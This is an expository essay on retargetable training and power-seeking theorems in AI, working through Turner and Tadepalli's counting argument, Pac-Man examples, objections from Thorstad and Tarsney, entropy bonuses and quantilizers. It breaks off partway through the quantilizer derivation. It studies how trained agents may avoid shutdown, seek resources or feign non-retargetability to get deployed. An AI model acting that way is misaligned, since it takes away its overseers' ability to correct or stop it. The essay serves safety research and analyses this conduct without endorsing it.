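# Can training procedures be made non-retargetable without losing capability?

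## What retargetable training is

Developers of modern AI systems choose an objective, a numerical score for what the system does, and run a training procedure that adjusts the system until it scores well. The procedure is retargetable if changing the objective changes what the trained system ends up doing. The same procedure usually works for many objectives. For example, a laboratory that has trained a program to play one video game can put in another game's scoring rule, run the same code, and get a program that plays the other game.

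Much of machine learning's practical value depends on this flexibility, but the flexibility may carry a risk. A theorem published in 2022 links retargetability to option-seeking, the tendency to act so that many future outcomes stay within reach, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. This tendency is often called power-seeking in the technical literature. This possible risk is why there is interest in training procedures whose results change little, or not at all, when the objective changes.

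### Training as a map from objectives to policies

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen. If a thermostat learns this way and its reward is highest when the room is at 18 degrees, training produces a policy that switches the heating on and off to keep the room near 18. If the reward is instead highest at 25 degrees, the same training procedure produces a different policy.

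A language model's policy is a probability distribution over the next piece of text, given the text so far. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer matches the key. Training with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers usually first train a network to predict large amounts of text, and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a narrower task or with a reward. Fine-tuning starts from a model called the base policy, and developers often keep the fine-tuned model close to it.

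The 2022 theorem comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). It treats the whole of training as a function that takes an objective θ and, since training involves chance, returns a probability distribution over policies. Each policy, acting in its environment, leads to some outcomes more often than others, so every objective θ gives every set of outcomes X a probability, p(X | θ). Retargetability is then a property of the training procedure, while option-seeking is a property of the policies it produces.

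Retargetability concerns only how the outcomes of training depend on the input, so the trained system need not "want" reward. Turner and Tadepalli warn that reward modifies a network during training without ensuring that the network pursues reward in new situations. One can study retargetability with an objective swap, which means keeping the procedure fixed, changing its objective (for example, by exchanging the rewards of two outcomes), and observing what changes in the results.

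### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To say that a policy changed "a little" one needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a base policy Q answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a fine-tuned policy P answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. The divergence of P from Q is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if the two policies were identical, and infinite if P sometimes gave an answer to which Q assigned zero probability.

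KL divergence is not a true distance, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. In the other direction, Q diverges from P by about 0.51 nats. Two policies at the same divergence from the base can also be far from each other. If we swap the objective in the example, so that training pushes "no" up to 90%, the new policy is again 0.37 nats from the base, but it is 1.76 nats from the policy that mostly answers "yes".

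A language model can write too many texts to sum over them all, so Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes estimating the sum by sampling texts from the policy in training, scoring them under both models, and averaging the difference in log-probability. Many developers subtract a multiple of this estimate, called a KL penalty, from the reward, though several training recipes from 2026 have dropped it.

### A robot, a ball and a flipped sign

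The word "retargetability" entered this discussion through *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint's essay on what optimization is. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from many starting points, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. A robot together with the vase it is carrying to a chosen spot is such a system, and so is a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

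The robot, the ball and the tree differ in how easily someone could change their target. Changing a few registers in the robot's memory would make it put the vase somewhere else, and the rest of its machinery would work as before. No change that small would generally make the ball settle elsewhere, because that would require reshaping the valley. Flint places the tree in between. It grows towards a certain form, and someone could change the shape of its leaves, but only by editing the genetic code in all of its cells at once. In this informal sense, a system is retargetable if a microscopic change could leave it still optimizing, but for a different target.

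Reinforcement learning on a language model is more like the robot than the ball, as an accident at OpenAI showed early on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes training a model to continue texts in a positive tone, during which a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was still pulled towards natural language while it optimized for the opposite sentiment. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce only such text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

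A sign flip reverses the whole ranking of outcomes, whereas the objective swaps in the theorem rearrange the rewards among outcomes. Still, a sign flip is about the smallest change one can make to a program, and the model stayed fluent even though its target moved to the opposite end of the scale.

### The definition, with Pac-Man

Flint's criterion depends on how small a change to a physical system can be. Turner and Tadepalli ignore the size of the change and ask what happens when the numbers in the objective are swapped. Their running example is a simplified moment in the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end at a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set containing only the death outcome, and B the set containing the two survival outcomes.

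The objective here is a utility function, which assigns a number to each of the three outcomes. For example, death might be worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping the values of death and the cherry gives a permuted version of the same objective. These three values can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a survival outcome gets it in the other four.

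A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every objective θ,

$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; p(A \mid \varphi\cdot\theta) < p(B \mid \varphi\cdot\theta)$$

Whenever an objective makes the procedure favour death, applying a fixed permutation to that objective makes the procedure favour survival. A stronger version uses several permutations instead of one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, paraphrase the stronger version as the existence of multiple permutations of rewards that would change the choice from one set to the other.

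A procedure can meet the definition from A to B but fail it from B to A. The definition restricts only what happens for objectives that favour A, so a procedure that never favours A meets it automatically.

### The maximizer, the random picker and the stubborn procedure

The first example is a procedure that always brings about the outcome with the highest utility. If death is strictly best, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry strictly best, so the maximizer survives. The same swap works for every objective that favours death, so the maximizer is retargetable from A to B. It is not retargetable from B to A. Swapping death and the cherry still leaves the apple best if it was best before, and no other single permutation works for every objective that favours survival, because four orderings favour survival and only two favour death. The counting theorem builds on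 this imbalance and shows that, for a retargetable procedure, at least as many permutations of any objective favour B as favour A.

The second procedure picks one of the three outcomes uniformly at random, without using the utilities. Death has probability 1/3 and survival 2/3, whatever the objective. Because no objective makes death more likely than survival, the condition in the definition never applies, so the random picker also counts as retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli make the same point, using the word "trivially", about random choice among the first moves of another game.

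It matters here that the procedure chooses a random destination and then competently goes there. A Pac-Man who made random moves would be a different case. The paper compares this to the difference between driving to a random place and turning the steering wheel at random.

The third procedure, called "stubborn", isn't influenced by the objective either, but it always chooses death. Rearranging the objective can't make it choose survival, so it is not retargetable from death to survival.

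Another decision-maker might be just as inflexible but always pick the cherry. Because it never favours death, it technically meets the definition of retargetable from A to B, even though nobody could retarget it.

| Procedure | Does swapping utilities change the outcome? | Retargetable from death to survival? | Survival over the six orderings of 10, 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | Yes | Yes | In four of six |
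| Picks an outcome at random | No | Yes, trivially | Probability 2/3 in each |
| Always picks death | No | No | Never |
| Always picks the cherry | No | Yes, trivially | Always |

### Stable is not the same as non-retargetable

A procedure is objective-stable if its behaviour changes little when someone swaps the objective. The random picker and both stubborn procedures are perfectly stable, but of the three, only the one that dies every time is non-retargetable in the theorem's sense.

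Replacing the maximizer with the random picker removes all of the objective's influence, which makes the procedure as stable as possible. Yet averaged over the six orderings, Pac-Man survives exactly as often as before, two times in three, because two of the three outcomes are survival outcomes. An even spread over outcomes favours the bigger set just as an even spread over objectives does. If staying alive stands for an AI system that avoids shutdown, then cutting the link to the objective has not made shutdown avoidance any less likely on average.

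Stability helps only if the behaviour it holds fixed is acceptable. A training procedure that always leads to resource gathering is as stable as one that always leads to safe shutdown. Swapping the reward and finding that behaviour doesn't change is therefore a poor test of safety.

Training on real language models provides a possible but unclear case of stability. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of reward errors in RLVR, discusses experiments in which researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. This suggests that most of the gain did not depend on what the reward measured. But the effect did not carry over to Llama or OLMo2 models, and researchers dispute the explanation. The effect looks more like a peculiarity of one family of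 base models than a property of the training method.

Robustness to errors in the reward is also easy to mistake for stability under an objective swap. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached with clean rewards. But the reward was still right on 60% of questions, so it favoured correct answers on balance. When they flipped 50%, the model learned nothing. Theory predicts collapse once the reward favours wrong answers on balance, and experiments on code generation support this.

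An objective can redirect training even if it is rarely wrong, provided the policy can find the error and use it. In controlled arithmetic tasks, a checker that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, so the training procedure was quite retargetable even though it tolerated random noise.

### Two questions about stability

Turner and Tadepalli list non-retargetable decision-making among the situations where their results do not apply. The easiest way for an algorithm to be non-retargetable is to be incompetent. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, whatever value the designers put on the items it might collect. It explores too poorly to be retargeted from staying in the room to leaving it. An algorithm that can reach the next rooms may stay when a key is worth more than a sword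 and leave when the two values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are often impressive *because* designers can redirect them in this way.

If that is right, non-retargetability and capability are in tension, and a designer who wants both has to restrict training more selectively than DQN's failures do. Candidate restrictions include imitation of human behaviour, penalties for leaving a base policy, fixed rules about forbidden actions, short planning horizons and weights that resist retraining. For each, we need to know whether making behaviour stable reduces option-seeking or only preserves whatever option-seeking was already there, and how much the stability reduces task performance.

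## Why retargetable training tends to produce option-seeking

The 2022 theorem has a short proof based on counting objectives. If a procedure is retargetable, every objective that leads it to the smaller set of outcomes has at least one, and often several, rearranged versions that lead it to the larger set. Staying active usually keeps more outcomes within reach, so the larger set tends to require staying active. Most of the disagreement is about what the count implies for real training.

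### The orbit of an objective

An objective in the Pac-Man example lists the utilities of death, the cherry and the apple, in that order. The objective (10, 5, 0) makes death the best outcome. Shuffling its numbers gives (10, 0, 5), (5, 10, 0), (5, 0, 10), (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10). These five objectives and the original form the *orbit* of (10, 5, 0). An objective with other numbers, such as (9, 5, 0), has its own orbit. Orbits grow quickly with the number of outcomes, and ten outcomes with ten different utilities give an orbit of more than 3.6 million objectives.

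Turner and Tadepalli make their claim about each orbit separately, comparing an objective only with shuffled versions of itself. This lets them say "most objectives" without saying how probable any objective is.

Simple retargetability requires one permutation that works for every objective. *n-fold retargetability* requires n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ for each orbit. Whenever an objective θ in the orbit makes the procedure favour outcome set A over B, these conditions must hold:

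1. Each rearranged objective φᵢ·θ makes the procedure favour B.
2. Each φᵢ·θ belongs to the set of objectives under consideration.
3. Different permutations never produce the same objective, even when they start from different objectives that favour A.

In Pac-Man, the utility maximizer is 2-fold retargetable from death to survival. Two objectives in the orbit favour death, and two swaps redirect each of them:

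| Objective that favours death | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | (5, 10, 0) | (0, 5, 10) |
| (10, 0, 5) | (0, 10, 5) | (5, 0, 10) |

All four results put the 10 on a fruit, and no two of them are the same.

### The counting argument

Theorem 3.6 of the paper states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit the objectives that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one.

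To prove it, take any orbit. Let S_A be the objectives in it that favour A, and S_B those that favour B. Applying φ₁ to everything in S_A gives a set of the same size, since a permutation never sends two objectives to one. By the first two conditions, this whole set lies inside S_B. The same is true of φ₂ and the rest, so S_B contains n sets that are each as large as S_A. By the third condition these sets do not overlap, and therefore

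$$|S_B| \;\ge\; \Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_i\cdot S_A\Big| \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\varphi_i\cdot S_A\big| \;=\; n\,|S_A|.$$

In Pac-Man, S_A has two members and S_B has four, so the bound holds exactly.

The proof fails without the third condition. Suppose a contrived procedure chooses death for (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 5), and survival for the other three orderings. Either of the two swaps turns every death-favouring objective into a survival-favouring one. But both swaps produce the same three objectives, so the ratio of survival-favouring to death-favouring objectives is three to three instead of two to one.

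The proof does not use reward, rationality or learning, and it would work for any function that takes shuffled inputs. Applying it to option-seeking requires a further argument that, in a given environment, a system reaches the larger set B by keeping its options open.

The count also leaves out how strongly each objective favours an outcome, so most objectives can favour B without making B more probable on average. Suppose a procedure reaches outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 under one objective, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 under a second, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 under a third. X is more probable than Y under two of the three objectives, Y is more probable than Z under two, and Z is more probable than X under two, as in a voting paradox. Yet all three outcomes have the same average probability, 1/3.

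### Choosing less hard does not help

One might hope to escape the theorem with a system that optimizes less aggressively. Turner and Tadepalli show that several such systems obey the same count. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold. A Boltzmann chooser picks every outcome with some probability, which rises exponentially with the outcome's utility. Even a minimizer, which always brings about the *worst* outcome by its own objective, usually survives. Here is how the six orderings of 10, 5 and 0 divide:

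| Decision rule | Favour survival | Favour death | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimizer | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann chooser (temperature 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer (threshold 3) | 2 | 0 | 4 |

When death is worth 10 or 5, death and one fruit both pass the satisficer's threshold, so they tie. When death is worth 0, only the fruits pass.

Averaged over the six orderings, Pac-Man survives two times in three under each of these rules, just as he does with the random picker. The rules choose outcomes only by their utility, so across all the orderings they choose each outcome equally often.

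Turner and Tadepalli generalize this to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Their result requires B to contain n copies of A, meaning that n swaps of outcomes each carry A into a different part of B without disturbing the other copies or changing the total set of options. The cherry and the apple are each a copy of death in this sense. The result also covers agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, as well as quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution.

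### From decision rules to training

For the rules in the table, anyone can compute which outcome follows from which utilities. Nobody can do that for a large training run. Turner has proposed a criterion that makes the calculation unnecessary. Let φ be a swap that exchanges the outcomes in A with an equal number of outcomes in B. The criterion requires that for every objective θ,

$$p(\varphi\cdot A \mid \varphi\cdot\theta) \;\ge\; p(A \mid \theta).$$

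If we move the rewards from A to its copy in B, training must lead to the copy at least as often as it led to A before. Suppose rewarding a simulated robot for moving right produces robots that go right 90% of the time. Then rewarding it in the same way for moving left should produce robots that go left at least 90% of the time.

The criterion is enough to make the procedure simply retargetable. If training favours A under θ, then

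$$p(B \mid \varphi\cdot\theta) \ge p(\varphi\cdot A \mid \varphi\cdot\theta) \ge p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \ge p(\varphi\cdot A \mid \theta) \ge p(A \mid \varphi\cdot\theta).$$

The first and fourth steps hold because φ·A is part of B. The second is the criterion, and the third is the assumption that θ favours A. The last applies the criterion to φ·θ, where a second swap undoes the first. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that training favours B under the swapped objective. Getting a ratio of n to one from n copies requires one more condition, roughly that swapping rewards between A and one copy does not make training less likely to reach the other copies.

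Turner and Tadepalli check a small case in which a learner has 100 trials to choose among five actions, each with a fixed reward. It mostly repeats the best action it has found, but with probability ε it tries another at random. The chance that it never tries the truly best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 8% if ε is 0.1, so the learner behaves much like a maximizer. In any orbit (the set of reward assignments made by shuffling the same rewards among the actions), at least four times as many assignments lead it to learn one of actions 2 to 5 as lead it to learn action 1.

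Researchers can test the criterion on larger systems by swapping rewards in a simulated environment and retraining, at least for a sample of objectives. Turner cautions that a sufficiently capable policy might pretend not to be retargetable so that its developers deploy it.

### Getting out of the first room

The longest application in the paper is to Montezuma's Revenge. A is the set of screens the player can see at step 1,000 without leaving the first room, and B is the set of screens that require leaving it. B is far larger than A because it includes other rooms, inventories and scores. A planner that brings about the screen with the highest reward is n-fold retargetable towards leaving, where n is the size of B divided by the size of A, rounded down.

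That n is enormous only because any screen may have any reward. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that typical reward functions of this kind would look like random noise to a human. They therefore also consider a reward with only four weights, one each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. A player who stays in the first room can end with the key or with nothing. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives three permutations, so n falls to 3. The strength of the tendency depends heavily on how people write objectives, which the theorem does not determine.

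Unlike the planner, which starts with every option, a learning algorithm can use only the options it happens to find. DQN, the algorithm that never leaves the first room, scored zero on this game in a published evaluation, so it never picked up the first key. The player needs that key to enter the rooms that hold the other items. DQN therefore receives zero reward at every step of training and learns the same behaviour whatever weights the designers choose.

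Go-Explore, a later algorithm, records how to get back to places it has discovered and explores from there. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be much more retargetable, because it can discover which inventories are available and get the one that has the highest reward. They base this on published results and the layout of the game, and did not train either algorithm with swapped rewards.

Turner and Tadepalli also show that the result depends on whether one permutes actions or outcomes. Suppose the player will die unless the first move is down the ladder. If designers can retarget a rule across the five possible first moves, it will tend to select one of the other four, and the player will die. A rule that they can retarget across later outcomes will tend to select down, since survival leads to more of them. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over single actions less worrying and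 less useful in practice.

### The conjecture about capability

Turner and Tadepalli speculate, based on the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore, that better algorithms are more retargetable. In their second example, the reward is 1 for the starting position and 0 for everything else, so any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If that reward is swapped with the one for finishing the game, only an algorithm that can finish the game will change its behaviour to match. Similarly, they argued in 2022 that trained agents already had an incentive to resist shutdown but didn't do so because they could not learn such complex behaviour.

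This conjecture is the strongest reason to expect non-retargetable training to reduce capability, but nobody has proved it, and results from two algorithms in one game are weak evidence for a general trend.

Making training non-retargetable need not always reduce capability, because retargetability concerns a particular pair of outcome sets. For example, a household robot could learn any of fifty chores, depending on its reward, and accept shutdown under every one of those rewards. Its training would be highly retargetable from one chore to another, but not from accepting shutdown to resisting it. The loss of capability should be greatest where the useful outcomes require resources or continued operation. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a robotic cartographer that we would *want* to protect itself from being deactivated.

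### Turner's ways out

Turner has named several ways in which a system could escape the argument, and most of them correspond to a condition of the theorem.

Designers might know enough about the objectives they will give the system to rule out most of those that reward option-seeking. Turner's deliberately contrived example is an environment where a green pixel appears exactly when the system has sought power, and every objective under consideration gives no reward if the pixel appears. This excludes the rearranged objectives that would reward power, so the second condition fails. Turner thinks this approach is risky because much of the alignment problem comes from not knowing what an objective will lead to.

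A training procedure can also avoid option-seeking if it has a built-in bias towards outcomes that need little power. Swapping the objective then doesn't change behaviour, so the first condition fails. Imitating people has this bias as long as those people do not seek extreme power. Learning algorithms that are too weak to find powerful positions also have it, by accident.

The symmetries may also fail, so that B does not contain copies of A for the purposes of training. For example, if two of a trillion actions lead to chocolate and the rest divide evenly between candy and a hug, a learner with a limited number of trials will almost never discover the chocolate, however high its reward. Turner doubts that broken symmetry offers much protection in general, since a little irregularity in the world should not make agents stop trying to stay alive.

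Finally, developers can choose not to act on policies at all. They might train a network only to study what it has learned, which gives up the benefits of an agent along with the risks. The theorems do not yet cover some settings, such as partially observed environments with infinitely many states, but this gap is no reason to think that a system in such an environment is safe.

Most proposals for making training non-retargetable rely on a built-in bias, because it is the option that still lets a system act on objectives its designers did not foresee.

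### Permuted objectives are not the ones people write

Designers don't choose objectives at random, a point the philosopher David Thorstad makes in two papers. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers of AI systems. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and a count over all permutations shows at most that they need to use some judgment.

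Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sharpens the objection with an example. Someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but most people who help could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options multiplies the permutations that favour crime without making crime noticeably more likely. Thorstad argues that, similarly, a system that has learned morality from reasonably good data is not *lucky* to prefer shutdown to harming people, however many permutations favour harm.

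The theorem's second condition lets us consider only plausible objectives. The count still holds if the permutations stay within that set, but otherwise the theorem is inconclusive. Thorstad's objection therefore does not refute the theorem. It shows that applying the theorem to a particular kind of training requires an argument that the permuted objectives are plausible for that training.

Thorstad offers some evidence that they are not. When GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research. I would not put much weight on this, because a chat model's answer about a hypothetical is a poor guide to what an agent does after heavy training on a reward.

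### Reward may not be what the system pursues

Thorstad's 2024 paper repeats Turner and Tadepalli's warning that a trained network may pursue something other than its reward. The theorem counts only the outcomes of training, so this warning does not refute it. But if the learned goals do not follow the reward closely, swapping rewards may not swap outcomes, in which case the first condition fails.

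Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 theorem assumes that a trained agent has learned some goal that fits the rewards it received in training. The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. The training rewards don't determine how much the agent values states it never encountered, so shuffling the values of those states produces other goals that fit the rewards equally well. By counting these goals, Krakovna and Kramar show that, under their simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

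This improves on shuffling the designer's objective, because Krakovna and Kramar no longer need to assume that people write random rewards or that the agent pursues the reward it was trained on. They need to assume instead that training doesn't strongly favor some of the goals that fit over others. If networks tend to generalize from their training as people intended, most of the shuffled goals are very improbable, and Thorstad's point about the old lady applies again. If networks often generalize in strange ways, the count is more informative. Which is closer to the truth is an empirical question about training.

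### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025) partly answers the sceptics in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by assuming we don't know an agent's goals. In the model, the agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent can bring about.

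If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent almost certainly chooses it. The agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. This adds to Turner and Tadepalli's count, which does not measure how much an agent would sacrifice for its options.

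In real choices, however, each option usually creates some opportunities and removes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what these agents will do. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two positions to choose from. In the protective position, it can eliminate one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the promotive position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

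An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other three gets an expected utility of 1 from the protective position and 5/6 from the promotive one. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care for the rest gets 1/3 from the protective position and 1/2 from the promotive one. Shuffling which outcome each agent hates or wants doesn't change these values. So we can't use permutation symmetry alone to determine which position is more powerful, and we need to know whether agents are likely to be easy or hard to please.

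The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. An agent with almost any goal would prefer that position to almost any other, unless its prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require a large sacrifice. Tarsney concludes that convergence on power is more useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of systems in a world of many competing parties, where seeking power is risky and prevents them from getting other things they might want.

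### From keeping options to taking over

Thorstad argues that even if many trained systems keep their options open, this is far from showing that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument for catastrophe requires. Thorstad's 2026 paper concentrates on the 2021 theorem that preceded Turner and Tadepalli's. That earlier theorem shows at most that agents tend to avoid shutdown and preserve options. The further claim that agents will gather resources at the expense of others is only a conjecture in the 2021 paper. An agent could also keep its options open for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

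Tarsney agrees that power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. If each friend in a group would accept whatever pizza toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. But when parties want different things and won't defer to each other, one party's power to get its way partly consists in the others being unable to stop it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also seek to disempower others.

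One of Thorstad's objections, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does something like count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do outside, and the theorem now implies that most objectives favour going in. Either this is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

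I think the second option is right. An objective people would actually use, such as one for building houses, gives all the sheep-counting states about the same low value. Adding more of these states changes the count over all permutations but not the behaviour of a system trained to build houses. Dreamland would not work as a fix for the same reason. The count is informative only when the outcomes in B differ in value under plausible objectives, as houses, cures and profits do.

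### What removing retargetability would achieve

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for option-seeking. If a training procedure doesn't meet that condition, the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will tend to produce option-seeking systems, but it may still produce them.

A procedure can also easily fail to meet the definition, because the permutations must work for every objective and a single exception is enough to fail. For example, if a procedure favours the smaller set when all rewards are zero, no permutation can change that, because permuting zeros gives the same zeros. Turner and Tadepalli therefore leave the all-zero reward out of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge.

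A procedure could make Pac-Man die whenever the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in any order, and survive under every other objective. No rearrangement of (10, 5, 0) leads to survival, so the procedure is not retargetable from death to survival. It still keeps Pac-Man alive under almost every objective.

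## Behaviour taken from a fixed distribution: imitation, action priors and quantilizers

A system that learns only by imitation has no utility function that someone could swap for another. Developers record people doing a task, and training makes the system more likely to do what those people did in the same situation. An accurate imitator would keep behaving like its demonstrators whatever rewards someone specified.

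Whether imitation makes training non-retargetable depends on the demonstrators. If they nearly always accept shutdown, the imitator does too, and permuting the rewards can't change that. If they usually resist shutdown, the imitator learns this wrong behaviour instead, and it is just as stable.

Imitation does have another input, the demonstrations. A company that records different people gets a different imitator, and the counting argument works for shuffled demonstrations as well as for shuffled rewards. But shuffled demonstrations are much less plausible, because a programmer can easily assign the wrong reward to an outcome but is unlikely to accidentally record thousands of employees fighting to keep their computers switched on.

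Turner takes this as a reason to want less expressive ways of directing AI systems. An expressive procedure lets developers ask for almost anything, including many things they would regret. Imitation rules out most of those mistakes, but also much that would be useful. Turner's example is that even a system that imitates you perfectly may struggle to do a backflip if you can't do one. The difficulty is greatest for people who want an AI system to do something no human can, such as ending the period of danger from AI, and who also want acceptable results from every setting they might try.

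### Random buttons and random endings

An action prior is a fixed probability distribution over actions that the system follows unless the objective leads it to deviate. The simplest one gives every action the same probability. This leads to very different behaviour from that of the random picker in the Pac-Man example, which survives two times in three, even though the two sound similar.

Suppose Pac-Man has to pass ten junctions, and at each one of the two turns leads to a ghost. There are 90 endings beyond the last junction, so with the ten deaths there are 100 outcomes. If Pac-Man turns at random, he gets through with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If he picks one of the 100 outcomes at random and then competently reaches it, he survives 90% of the time.

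KL divergence shows the same contrast. Keeping only the runs in which Pac-Man survives gives a distribution that diverges from the original policy by ln 1,024, or about 6.9 nats, for random turns, but by only about 0.1 nats for random endings. An objective therefore has to shift behaviour far from a uniform prior over actions to get Pac-Man past the ghosts, but hardly at all from a uniform prior over outcomes.

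Turner attributes the difference to a bottleneck. If most goals require the same few preparatory steps, random actions will rarely complete those steps. If they usually did, most actions would be useful for most goals.

The protection comes from incompetence, as it does for DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, and it prevents useful work as much as it prevents option-seeking. An action prior taken from human behaviour is more useful but gives less protection. People routinely get through bottlenecks by looking before they cross the road, saving money and keeping their jobs, so a system that imitates them will also keep some of its options open.

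### When a bonus for randomness favours survival

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward, which pays the policy for being unpredictable. The entropy of a policy π in state s is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s).$$

The entropy bonus is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, when four moves are equally likely, and zero when only one action is possible. For a single decision, the bonus pulls the policy towards a uniform action prior. Over many steps, it also rewards staying alive, because a dead agent can no longer collect it.

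Suppose Pac-Man can move safely in four directions forever, the bonus has weight 1, and each later step counts 1% less than the one before. The bonus is then 1.39 per step, so his future bonuses are worth 1.39/0.01, or about 139. A reward of 10 for walking into a ghost is too small to make him give them up. If the bonus has weight 0.01 instead, his future bonuses are worth only 1.39, so he walks into the ghost.

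Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, studied agents whose only reward is entropy. These agents prefer places from which many different futures are possible. Death allows only one action forever, so it has no value to them, and they avoid it without being instructed to.

In one simulation, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put such an agent in an arena of four rooms, each with food in a corner. The agent had nine possible moves, lost a unit of energy at every step, and could move only while it had energy left. It roamed through all four rooms when its energy was high, but headed for food with little or no randomness when its energy was low. An agent that chose every move at random died before it had seen much of the arena. The first agent was rewarded for randomness, but it sometimes had to behave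 quite predictably to keep collecting that reward.

Adding a large entropy bonus to make a system less single-minded may give it an incentive to stay active under every objective. Changing the objective would not remove this kind of option-seeking.

The effect disappears if the bonus measures closeness to a fixed default policy instead of randomness. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider replacing H(s) with the negative KL divergence from the default. If the default is uniform over the n available actions, the new term is H(s) − ln n, which is never above zero. An agent that follows the default earns zero at every step, as does a dead agent, so staying alive or reaching a state with more actions no longer earns anything by itself. In this respect, a KL penalty is safer than an entropy bonus.

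### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a utility function. It starts with a base policy, which might give each action the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 the quantilizer only imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the base policy might take.

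Suppose, for example, that an assistant has to raise money for a charity. Its base policy, learned from human fundraisers, holds a bake sale 50% of the time, a raffle 40% and a sponsored run 9%, and it deceives donors 1% of the time. The utility function counts only the money raised, and the plans are listed from least to most profitable. A maximizer always deceives the donors. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the last two plans, which together make up 10% of the base policy, so it holds a sponsored run 90% of the time and deceives donors 10% of the time.

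The guarantee follows from the way the quantilizer samples. Write P for the base policy, Q for the quantilizer and T for the set of actions it keeps. For any event E,

$$Q(E) = \frac{P(E \cap T)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{P(E)}{q}.$$

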